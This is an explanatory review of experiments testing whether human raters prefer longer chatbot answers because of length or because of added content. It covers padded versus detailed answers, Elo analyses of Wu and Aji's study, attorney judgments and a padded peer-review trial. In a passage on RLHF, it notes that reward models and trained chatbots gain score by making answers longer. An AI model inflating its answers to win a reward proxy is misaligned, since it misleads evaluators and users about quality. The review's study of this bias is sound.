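# Controlled evidence that human raters prefer longer chatbot answers

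## What a controlled test of length preference requires

In chatbot evaluation, a length effect is a change in a person's judgment of an answer caused by its length rather than its content. Length effects matter because human judgments determine which chatbots rank highest and partly shape how new ones are trained to write. People comparing answers often pick the longer one, but longer answers also tend to contain more information, which is a good reason to prefer them. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies length while keeping content the same, which is hard to design.

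### How people compare answers, and where their choices go

The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater (also called an annotator) reads one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Some raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through an online platform and pay per task or per study. Others are experts, chosen for their education or subject knowledge.

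*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly careful version run by NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, which left just over 40,000 comparisons. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference between two valid answers still has to choose one, and a slight preference for length could decide many of those cases.

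One use of the data is to rank chatbots. The standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, gives each chatbot a score s and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A's score is one point higher than B's, A's predicted win rate is about 73%. Elo ratings, used in chess, apply the same idea in different units.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, describe the fitting as minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ranking formula. This loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever reason the rater had for choosing it. If chosen answers are usually longer,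 the reward model can reduce the loss by scoring longer answers higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that on two of its three datasets, one of them a set of 19,600 human-labelled comparisons, answers of a given length scored barely higher after training, and most of the overall gain in score came from a shift to longer answers.

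### Why the correlation settles nothing

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024 preprint, published in conference proceedings in November 2025), Hu, Song and colleagues examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. They interpreted this as a length bias in human labelling.

The labels don't fully support that reading, because some are not human. The 14 include versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, as Wang and colleagues point out, and another set labelled by a reward model. But Saito and colleagues found the same pattern in HH-RLHF, an early collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, also found it in 26,804 comparisons by clinicians.

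The bigger problem is that longer answers could win more often even if no rater cared about length. Suppose the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are γF + βL, where F is the number of extra useful facts in A, L is its extra length in hundreds of words, γ is the effect of each extra fact, and β is the effect of each extra hundred words. If every extra hundred words brings k extra facts, then F = kL and the log-odds become (γk + β)L. We can then estimate only the sum γk + β, which can be well above zero even if β is zero, or negative because raters dislike reading more.

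Nobody in this literature seems to dispute the point in principle. Hu and colleagues themselves say that attributing preference to length alone is an oversimplification. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, and adds that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers.

Measuring more features is of limited help in isolating the effect of length. Elhassan and colleagues predicted clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons from different groups of features. For each group they reported a pseudo-R², which measures how much the features improve on a model without any. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, while rated accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551. All features together reached 0.731, far below the sum of the two groups, which suggests that the groups largely carry the same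 information. The researchers also grouped length with completeness, which is close to what "detail" means. They present these analyses as a way to explore mechanisms and make no causal claim.

### Padding, detail and layout

An answer can be made longer with detail, which gives the reader new information, or with padding, which doesn't. Formatting such as headings, bullet points and line breaks also makes an answer take up more of the screen, while adding few words or none.

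A test of length preference should also control for layout, because raters may prefer certain layouts regardless of length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a training dataset called Skywork. When only one answer in a pair used a list-like structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. They attribute these choices to human annotators, though Skywork combines human-labelled and model-labelled datasets. There is little direct evidence from humans. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed two people, one of them the author, 30 pairs with the same content in formatted text and in plain prose. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on barely more than half the pairs. This is too little evidence to say whether people prefer formatted text, but an experiment that compares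 a long answer with headings to a short paragraph still changes both length and layout.

An invented example shows the difference between padding and detail. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and receives three answers, each a plain paragraph. The short answer gives four steps in 50 words: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, work in detergent, and wash the shirt. The padded answer gives the same steps in 100 words, with an opening that repeats the question and a closing that wishes the reader luck. The detailed answer also has 100 words but uses the extra 50 to add two useful facts: any stain remover should be tested on a hidden seam, and the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain is gone, because heat sets it.

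| Pairing | Raters favour the answer named second | Raters tie, or favour the answer named first |
|---|---|---|
| Short against padded | A length effect, since only length differs | A tie means length made no difference; a win for the short answer means padding cost it votes |
| Short against detailed | Ambiguous: a taste for length and a taste for information predict the same choice | The two facts were not worth the extra reading |
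| Padded against detailed | Raters value the information, since length is equal | Raters overlooked the facts or did not want them |

Only comparing a short answer with a padded one, which gives the same information in more words, isolates the effect of length. Ordinary preference data mostly resemble comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one. If raters prefer the detailed answer, they may be responding to its length, its extra information, or both.

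The three comparisons together can test whether the effects of length and information add up. Suppose raters prefer the padded answer to the short one 60% of the time, and the detailed answer to the short one 80% of the time. In log-odds, those advantages are about 0.4 and 1.4, so length would account for 0.4 of the detailed answer's advantage and information for the remaining 1.0. If that split is right, raters should prefer the detailed answer to the padded one about 73% of the time. A very different result would mean that the two effects do not simply add up.

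### The designs in use

Researchers rarely get pairs of answers that differ only in length. The simplest method is to ask a language model for a short answer and a long one, and the next section covers an experiment with answers of about 50 and 100 words. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "concise" and "detailed" answers to the same questions and got averages of 112 and 488 words, which are unlikely to hold the same content. Instructions that sound stricter can have the same flaw. The rewriting prompt in *One Bias After Another* (2026) calls for a version two to three times longer "while keeping the same answer", but it also calls for more explanation and additional context, so the longer version contains more information even though the final answer is the same.

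Padding a fixed text comes closer to isolating length. In the purest version, which Saito and colleagues describe from earlier work on AI judges, researchers took answers that were lists and repeated some of the items, which added no new information. But a list that names the same fruit twice looks broken, and a rater who rejects it may be reacting to the oddity rather than the length. Asking a model to pad more naturally lets new content back in. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their "verbose" condition with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise that grows to 41 words, adding mentions of jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. As a sensible precaution, they rewrote the long version back into a short one and used that as the comparison, so that both texts had passed through the rewriting model. This controls for quirks of the model's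 style, but the long version still contains the added information. A later section covers padding experiments on people, including this one.

The opposite approach is truncation, which shortens a complete answer by cutting it. This has the advantage that the remaining words are identical in both versions. But the cut removes content along with length, and the shortened answer may stop before it reaches its point. Raters who prefer the full text may therefore be responding to its ending rather than its length.

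Length matching removes the difference in length instead of creating one. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each chatbot's answer with the reference from its own band. This kind of comparison can show which source people prefer at equal length but not, by itself, how much length would have mattered. A band 200 words wide can also still pair a 40-word answer with a 190-word one. Asking for a given length can also change quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 800–1,000-word references had a 67% win rate against a common baseline, compared with 71% for the 600–800-word references.

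The last option is to leave the answers alone and adjust for length afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises the best-known version, the length-controlled win rate, in which a regression predicts preferences partly from length and the length term is then removed. Much of its appeal is that it works on existing data. But unless the regression also includes a measure of the facts, the coefficient on length is the earlier sum, γk + β, so removing it strips out credit for useful detail along with any length effect. Saito and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 compared answers to three writing prompts, the relation between extra words and preference had a different shape for each prompt, so a single correction will fit some questions badly.

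### Adding words and cutting them in one study

Each manipulation has its own confound, so it makes sense to combine two whose confounds differ. Soumik did this with 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs. The expansion pairs compared a base answer, averaging 64 words, with a version averaging 178 words that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The truncation pairs compared a full answer of about 485 words with the same text cut at a sentence boundary to about 182. The same design could be used with human raters, but Soumik's judges were five language models, so the results are not evidence of what people prefer.

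A judge who cares only about length should pick the longer text in both sets. One who cares only about completeness should rate the two texts in an expansion pair equally or lean toward the shorter one, and should pick the full text over the truncated one. A judge who cares about neither should show no preference in either set.

Soumik scored the expansions as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) were near zero. All five picked the complete text in at least 88% of truncation pairs. Claude and GPT-4o showed no preference for longer answers when the extra length added nothing else, so their choice of the complete text probably reflects completeness. For the other three, the truncation pairs are weak evidence of a preference for completeness,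 because a judge that simply prefers long answers would score just as well. Telling the two preferences apart in those models would require comparing padded and detailed answers of equal length.

In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the arithmetic is right. But if the writing model failed to lengthen the text that often, it may well have failed to follow the instruction to add no facts too. Anyone repeating this test with people should fix the length failures and have someone read the pairs to check for added facts.

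### Preference, belief and detection

Researchers also have to decide what to ask raters. Preference is which answer a rater would rather have. Belief is whether, or how strongly, a rater thinks an answer is correct. Detection is whether a rater notices a real error. Researchers can measure detection only if they know where the errors are, so they often plant them. They can then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of errors or wrong answers that raters fail to flag.

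Length could affect preference and judged accuracy separately. A reader might find a padded answer tiresome but still trust it more, or enjoy a long answer but still catch its mistake. Elhassan and colleagues show that preference and judged accuracy can differ within the same person, since their clinicians both chose between answers and scored each one's accuracy from −2 to +2. The clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. But in 39.0%, the chosen answer scored no higher on accuracy than the rejected one, so something other than the accuracy score decided the choice. Part of that 39% must come from the coarse scale, on which two answers of slightly different accuracy can easily get the same score.

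Those accuracy scores reflect what the raters believe. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose, the answer gets a good score and the data don't show the error. Measuring how often raters miss errors therefore requires an answer key that doesn't depend on their judgment.

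## Short and long answers judged by crowdworkers and experts

Researchers can know which answers contain errors by planting the errors themselves. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance*. They also varied the length of the answers, and asked crowdworkers and a small group of experts to compare them. Both groups tended to prefer longer answers. Wu and Aji describe the experts as the judges least biased toward length, but the experts' ratings differed more between long and short answers than the crowdworkers' did.

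### Twelve versions of every answer

Wu and Aji started with 80 test questions that the developers of the chatbot Vicuna released. They dropped the coding, mathematics and estimation questions, which take extra effort to check, and the role-play and creative writing questions, where raters' tastes differ more. That left 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress.

GPT-4 answered each question in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. It wrote each of these in roughly 100 words and again in roughly 50, for a total of 12 versions per question. GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested mistakes, so Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited them by hand where necessary.

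In the example question about stress, the correct answer recommends exercise, a healthy diet, sleep, relaxation and a support network. The version with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with an invented professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Most readers could reject the coffee advice without checking it, but they would have to look up John Zen to learn that he doesn't exist.

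The instructions for long and short answers differed only in the word count they requested. GPT-4 wrote each short answer from scratch and was not instructed to make the same points as in the long one. The longer answers therefore probably contain more detail, not just padding, and raters could have preferred them for that information.

Wu and Aji compared each version with every other version on all 40 questions, in both left-right orders, making 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave about 14 judgments each, so each comparison got roughly one judgment. All the workers came from English-speaking countries and had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They could pick either answer or declare a tie, but couldn't submit a choice for the first 20 seconds. This delay is a fairly weak safeguard, since most people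 need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers.

The 20 experts each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not subject specialists, and the questions didn't require specialist knowledge. Because experts cost more, Wu and Aji gave them a sample of only 200 comparisons, ten per person. The experts spent about two minutes on each. Differences between the groups may therefore come from education, care or time spent rather than subject knowledge.

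### From votes to win chances

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, treating each of the 12 versions as a player and each comparison as a game. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each game, A's rating changes to R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. If both versions start at 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, and a win for A raises its rating to 1016 and lowers B's to 984. A win over a much lower-rated opponent changes the ratings less, because the winner's expected score was already close to 1.

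One point on the earlier Bradley–Terry scale equals 174 Elo points. The updating procedure makes the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ranks chatbots by researchers' votes, avoids the problem by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once.

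The ratings from Wu and Aji's human judges were as follows.

| Mistakes in the answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Crowd gap | Experts, long | Experts, short | Expert gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 970 | 121 | 1162 | 1029 | 133 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 72 | 1137 | 964 | 173 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 80 | 1024 | 873 | 151 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 88 | 892 | 832 | 60 |
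| Spelling | 1041 | 941 | 100 | 1138 | 986 | 152 |
| Grammar | 1015 | 921 | 94 | 1108 | 855 | 253 |
| Average gap | | | 93 | | | 154 |

For correct answers, the crowdworkers' gap of 121 points gives the long version a win chance of about 67%, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' gap of 133 points gives it about 68%. On this pair alone the two groups are practically the same. They differ more on average: across all six pairs, the gap is 93 points for crowdworkers, or a 63% win chance, and 154 points for experts, or 71%. (Wu and Aji don't report the averages or the win chances, but both follow from their ratings.)

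Both groups rated the long version higher in every row. This is good evidence that people preferred the 100-word answers in this experiment, whatever their reason.

### Were experts more or less biased toward length?

Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge. Citing a chart of each group's choices by answer length, they say that GPT-4 was the most biased toward longer text and the experts were the least. GPT-4 also had the largest average gap in Elo ratings between long and short answers, at 316 points, but the experts' gap was larger than the crowdworkers'. Wu and Aji later say that experts preferred long answers more strongly than crowdworkers did when judging helpfulness.

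Ties could explain why experts look less biased toward longer answers than crowdworkers in the chart, but more biased in the Elo ratings. Wu and Aji report that the experts were more likely to declare ties. In an invented example, crowdworkers choose the longer answer 55% of the time, the shorter one 30% and a tie 15%, while experts choose the longer one 50% of the time, the shorter one 10% and a tie 40%. The experts pick the longer answer less often, but Elo counts a tie as half a win for each answer, so longer answers score 70% with the experts and 62.5% with the crowdworkers.

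Ties can't explain why the crowdworkers' gap is smaller, though. A tie brings two ratings closer together, so the experts' extra ties should have reduced the experts' gap.

Careless voting by crowdworkers is a better explanation, but it doesn't fully explain their ratings. If crowdworkers had the same preferences as experts but cast four in ten votes at random, the experts' 71% preference for long answers would shrink to about 63%, which is what the crowdworkers' ratings imply. But random votes should weaken every other preference too. In the experts' ratings, answers without mistakes were on average 234 points above answers with major errors, a win chance of 79%. With four in ten votes cast at random, that would fall to 68%, but the crowdworkers' actual gap was only about 50 points, or 57%.

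So general carelessness may explain why the crowdworkers' length gap was smaller, but not why they penalized major errors so little. They seem to have been especially poor at noticing errors, or else cared less about them. Length also mattered more to them relative to accuracy. Their average length gap (93 points) was nearly twice their penalty for major errors (50), whereas the experts' length gap (154) was about two-thirds of their penalty (234). I put the most weight on this comparison, and by that measure Wu and Aji are right that the experts were less swayed by length.

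The expert results also call for caution because the sample is small. The 12 versions form 66 possible pairings, so 200 comparisons provide only about three per pairing. The 68% chance that a long correct answer beats a short one is therefore mostly inferred from how each did against other versions. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the gap between any two versions is around 70 points for experts. The experts' gaps, which range from 60 to 253 points, could easily be off by that much by chance.

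The average is more reliable, because about 110 of the 200 comparisons paired a long answer with a short one. Its standard error is about 30 points, or more if some of the 20 experts had unusual tastes. The two groups differ by 61 points, about twice that standard error, which suggests a real difference but does not establish one.

The small sample also biases the experts' ratings toward 1000, where all the versions started. Each version played about 33 expert games, which is only enough, with an adjustment factor of 32, to move a rating about four-fifths of the way to where it would settle. If the experts had judged as many games as the crowdworkers, their average gap might have been closer to 190 points than 154. The small sample therefore makes the experts' preference for longer answers less certain, but probably doesn't exaggerate it.

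### Accuracy, helpfulness and language rated separately

In a second round, Wu and Aji asked raters to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. They argued that a single overall choice hides how much weight each criterion gets. They calculated separate Elo ratings for each criterion, a method they called the Multi-Elo Rating System. The rating gaps between long and short correct answers varied widely across the criteria.

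| What raters compared | Crowd gap | Long answer's win chance | Expert gap | Long answer's win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (first round) | 121 | 67% | 133 | 68% |
| Accuracy | 93 | 63% | 140 | 69% |
| Helpfulness | 62 | 59% | 229 | 79% |
| Language | 29 | 54% | 41 | 56% |

Experts and crowdworkers differ most on helpfulness. The pattern isn't limited to correct answers, since the average gap over all six pairs is also 229 points for experts, compared with about 72 for crowdworkers. If the experts judged roughly as many comparisons as in the first round, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

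This preference for longer answers isn't clearly a bias. The instructions defined helpfulness as relevance and whether the answer addressed the question, "taking into account the depth of the response given". A 100-word answer has room for more depth than a 50-word one, so an expert who followed the instructions would often choose it. Wu and Aji similarly explain that longer answers tend to convey more information. The experts' larger gap may just mean that they read the answers and instructions more carefully. Testing for a bias would require giving similar raters a padded answer with no more information than the short one.

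The accuracy ratings are harder to defend, because neither the long nor the short correct answer contained a planted error and raters could judge two answers equally accurate. The experts' ratings still give the long answer a 69% chance of being judged more accurate. Over all six pairs, the experts' average accuracy gap was 158 points, slightly more than their gap for overall quality.

Some experts may have counted completeness as part of accuracy, or a good general impression of the longer answer may have influenced their accuracy judgment. Wu and Aji found signs of the second effect in GPT-4. When they asked it about accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers (1158) above the long answers with one minor error (1120). When they asked for all three judgments in one prompt, it rated the long flawed answers (1221) above the short correct ones (1146). They therefore used separate prompts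 for GPT-4, but the human raters answered all three questions on the same screen. Having different people judge each quality would test whether the human ratings were affected in the same way.

The separate questions did little to improve the crowdworkers' judgments. Crowdworkers rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955) almost equally on accuracy, while experts rated them 1040 and 787. In a discussion headed "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", Wu and Aji took this as a strong warning against relying on crowdworkers.

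### How length traded off against mistakes

In the overall ratings, crowdworkers rated long answers with major factual errors (1025) above short correct ones (970), which implies they would choose the long answer about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answers (1029) above the long ones (892), which implies they would choose the short answer about 69% of the time.

Length still helped with the experts when the errors were minor. They rated long answers with one minor error at 1137, which gives them a 65% chance of beating the short correct answer. Long answers with about three minor errors scored 1024, almost the same as the short correct answer. Halving the length of a correct answer therefore lowered the experts' rating about as much as adding three minor errors to a long one. Crowdworkers took off 121 points for halving the length, nearly twice the 66 they took off a long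 answer for several major errors.

Wu and Aji summarise these results by saying that both groups rated long, incorrect answers as better than or equal to short, correct ones. The crowdworkers' ratings fit that summary, but the experts' ratings fit it only when the long answers had minor errors.

The experts' preference for the short correct answer over the long one with major errors also comes from the small sample, and the 137-point gap is only about twice its standard error. It is more believable because the experts' ratings drop at every step from no errors to one minor error, several minor errors and several major errors, for both long and short answers. The crowdworkers, however, rated the short answer with one minor error above the short answer with none.

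The experts behind the 65% figure probably missed the minor errors rather than knowingly accepting them in exchange for fuller answers. They also rated the long answers with one minor error higher for accuracy (1090) than the short correct answers (1040). If they had spotted the error, they should have marked the answer down for accuracy, whatever they thought of its length. Missing it would be unsurprising when the error was an invented name or a slightly wrong number. Wu and Aji say that their human judges generally didn't check facts thoroughly unless an error was glaring.

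Experts did notice at least some major errors, since they rated the long answers containing them at 963 for accuracy, below the short correct ones. We can't calculate what share of either kind of error raters missed, because the study didn't ask them to mark the errors they found. A later section covers studies that did.

Experts also rated long answers with grammatical mistakes above short correct ones (1108 to 1029). Wu and Aji's example of a long answer with such mistakes begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation". Their abstract reports that answers with factual errors were rated more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Only the crowdworkers' ratings fully fit that description. Crowdworkers rated all three kinds of long answer with factual errors above both the short correct answers (970) and the long answers with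 grammatical mistakes (1015), whereas experts penalised major factual errors far more heavily than bad grammar.

### Evidence since 2023

Wu and Aji published a peer-reviewed version at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025, but the experiment dates from 2023. All the answers came from that year's GPT-4, and 100 words is short for an answer from many later chatbots. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human raters since, either with newer models or with a larger group of experts, though a few later studies are relevant to parts of it.

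*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that length had a stronger association with people's ratings of chatbot answers than any other feature it measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. This analysis adjusts for the question, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. When participants later rated two answers from the same model, length still had a positive but smaller weight (1.84). Comparing answers from one model removes many differences in quality, but the longer answer can still include more information.

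Zhao and colleagues offer a looser comparison of experts and the public. They collected over 20,000 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, starting with 102 researchers who had each written at least two peer-reviewed publications. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes, length had a coefficient of 0.141. They compared this with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and 0.33 in Search Arena, a similar site for chatbots that search the web. They interpret the lower figure as reduced length bias.

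That seems to contradict Wu and Aji's Elo ratings, in which experts had the larger gap between short and long answers. But Zhao and colleagues' study differed in much more than its raters. Their platform used specialised questions, gave both chatbots the same retrieved papers, and removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Any of these could lower the coefficient. Like the length-controlled win rate, the coefficient also doesn't separate length from detail.

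Their results on citations fit better with Wu and Aji's finding that experts pay more attention to content. Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims (a coefficient of 0.155) and marked down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradictory (−0.154). Search Arena voters rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally (0.29 and 0.27).

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a new experiment. It recruited 51 practising attorneys with 3 to 35 years of experience to compare responses to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The attorneys chose the higher-quality response in 66.9% of comparisons, but that response was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so it is unclear whether they were responding to quality or length.

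To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent response and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, for example, the new target was 2,200. Twelve of the attorneys then judged 300 altered pairs whose original versions they had already judged. Their preference for the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

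Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then the first win rate is 50 + Q + L and the second is 50 + Q − L. Solving for both gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Under this model, about two-thirds of the excellent responses' advantage was associated with length, and they would have won 57% of the time against other responses of equal length.

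This is a larger and cleaner test of expert raters than Wu and Aji's 200 comparisons, because the same person compared the same excellent response with a shorter one and then a longer one. It still doesn't isolate length, because the model wrote the longer response from scratch and the extra words may have contained useful legal analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured a bias.

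Two other results make it somewhat more plausible that the attorneys used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the higher-quality response won about as often in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). If attorneys were rewarding extra analysis, a bigger difference in length should usually have produced a stronger preference. The attorneys also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although in about half the pairs one response was at least 595 words longer than the other. At ordinary reading speed, those extra words alone would take well over two minutes. Attorneys are used to skimming documents, so speed doesn't prove carelessness, but Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved may have come from favouring the longer response.

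## Adding words without adding information

The attorneys who favoured longer responses may have preferred them for their extra legal analysis. Three studies come closer to testing the effect of added words alone, and their results conflict. Machine-learning researchers gave higher ratings to padded peer reviews, graduate students rated slightly reworded chatbot answers about the same as the originals, and crowdworkers usually preferred the shorter of two chatbot answers.

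### A randomised trial with padded peer reviews

The best-controlled of these experiments used human referees' reports on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, instead of chatbot answers (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, 2025).

The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and lengthened it by hand. They turned the heading of each text box into an opening sentence, repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, wrote out the text of multiple-choice items such as the soundness rating, and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

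The 458 evaluators were volunteers who had worked on the same conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched evaluators to papers that were close to their own research but that they hadn't handled, so none had seen the original review. They then randomly assigned each person to the original or the padded version and provided the paper itself. The evaluators knew the study was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it concerned length.

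On a 7-point scale of overall quality, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. Goldberg and colleagues also compared every score for a padded review with every score for its original, and calculated how often the padded version scored higher, counting a tie as half. This share, which they call τ, would be 0.5 if padding had no effect. It was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69.

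If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.64 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. On the Elo scale, the same τ is about 100 points, close to the average gap of 93 points between long and short answers in Wu and Aji's crowdworker ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because τ is based on scores from different people, while Wu and Aji's workers chose between two answers.

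Evaluators also rated their agreement with four statements about the review on a 5-point scale from −2 to +2. Padding raised the scores for all four, and each increase remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Quality | Statement about the review | τ | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It covers all the required aspects | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | It gives the authors constructive feedback | 0.60 | 0.37 |
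| Substantiation | It supports its evaluations well | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding | It shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The large effect on coverage may not be entirely a mistake. A padded review had more text in its boxes and mentioned things like soundness and ethics in prose, so an evaluator could reasonably think it covered more of what the form asked for. The higher substantiation scores are harder to justify, because repeating a criticism or copying out the abstract of a paper the evaluator already has doesn't support the criticism any better. The 0.31-point rise in substantiation is therefore the clearest sign that length itself, or the good impression it made, influenced the scores.

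Meta-reviewers, who oversee reviews, seemed only slightly less swayed by added length than ordinary reviewers. Their τ was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for ordinary reviewers, but its interval of 0.52 to 0.71 is too wide to show whether the two groups differ.

The main statistical weakness is that the trial used only ten reviews. Goldberg and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the evaluators within each review, so the intervals reflect how much the result might change with different evaluators but not with different reviews. They also note that the ratings had no consequences for anyone, and that people might read more carefully if a reviewer's award depended on the score.

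The trial is relevant to expert raters of chatbot answers, even though it used a different kind of text. Its evaluators were researchers who judged a technical text in their own field and had the source document to consult. They still rewarded padding, although few studies of chatbot answers use raters as well placed to spot it.

The effect could be smaller for chatbots. Evaluators may have wanted to reward the effort that a busy person seemed to have put into a long review, and a long chatbot answer does not suggest similar effort. The evaluators also had no use for the review themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question has to read through the padding to find the answer, and may resent it.

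### An equivalence test on reworded answers

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the biases of AI judges, which required rewrites that changed an answer's wording without changing its quality. To check the rewrites, they had six computer science graduate students compare 250 rewritten answers with the originals. Three students rated each pair. The questions came from nine standard test sets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

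The students compared each rewrite with the original on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent. The rewrites averaged 3.01 for preserving the facts, 2.98 for keeping the reasoning intact, 2.96 for retaining all the key points and 2.94 for overall quality.

Averages this close to 3 don't by themselves show that the versions are equivalent. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the true average is exactly 3. For overall quality, they did not (p = 0.086). But a study can also fail to find a difference because it is too small. With only ten pairs and the same spread of ratings, the test would have missed a true average of 3.3 more often than not.

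An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true average lies outside a chosen margin, and checks whether the data contradict it. Researchers choose the margin before testing, as the largest difference they are willing to treat as negligible. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.30, so they ran one test against an average of 2.70 or lower and another against an average of 3.30 or higher. If the data contradict both, the researchers can conclude that the true average lies between 2.70 and 3.30.

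The completeness ratings of the 250 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.51, so the standard error of their average was 0.51/√250, or about 0.032. The average of 2.96 was about 8 standard errors above 2.70 and more than 10 below 3.30. The test required only about 1.65 in each direction. The other three ratings passed by similar margins.

The conclusion depends on the margin, and 0.30 is fairly generous. Xu and colleagues justify it as less than a tenth of the scale, but most ratings were close to 3, so 0.30 is more than half a standard deviation. The padding effect in the peer-review trial was about that large in standard deviations, so an effect of that size could have counted as negligible here. But the data are much more precise than the margin requires. The 95% confidence interval for overall quality runs from about 2.87 to 3.01, which all but rules out an average preference for the rewrites.

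It is less clear that the students were rating padding. Xu and colleagues made both wordier and terser rewrites of every answer, and they describe the pairs in the human evaluation only as "Verbosity pairs". If the sample contained both kinds, opposite effects could have cancelled out. For example, ratings of 3.2 for wordier answers and 2.8 for terser ones would average 3. In 4.7% of individual ratings, students judged the rewrite less complete than the original, which would be odd if it had only added words. Either some rewrites were terser, the rewriting model sometimes dropped a point, or the students occasionally made mistakes.

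The wordier rewrites were also only slightly longer. Xu and colleagues told a language model to add "a small number of explanatory or transitional phrases", and they don't report the average increase in length with the human results. In their published example, a 28-word answer about a man lying on moss in a forest grows to 44 words, mostly through phrases like "we can see that" and "in this case". The terser version has 19 words.

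The wording of the questions probably pulled the ratings toward 3. Asking whether a rewrite keeps the original's key points tells students to look for missing ones, so even a student who enjoyed wordy answers had little reason to give more than a 3. The overall question was also about whether the rewrite was of comparable quality, rather than which version the student would prefer to receive.

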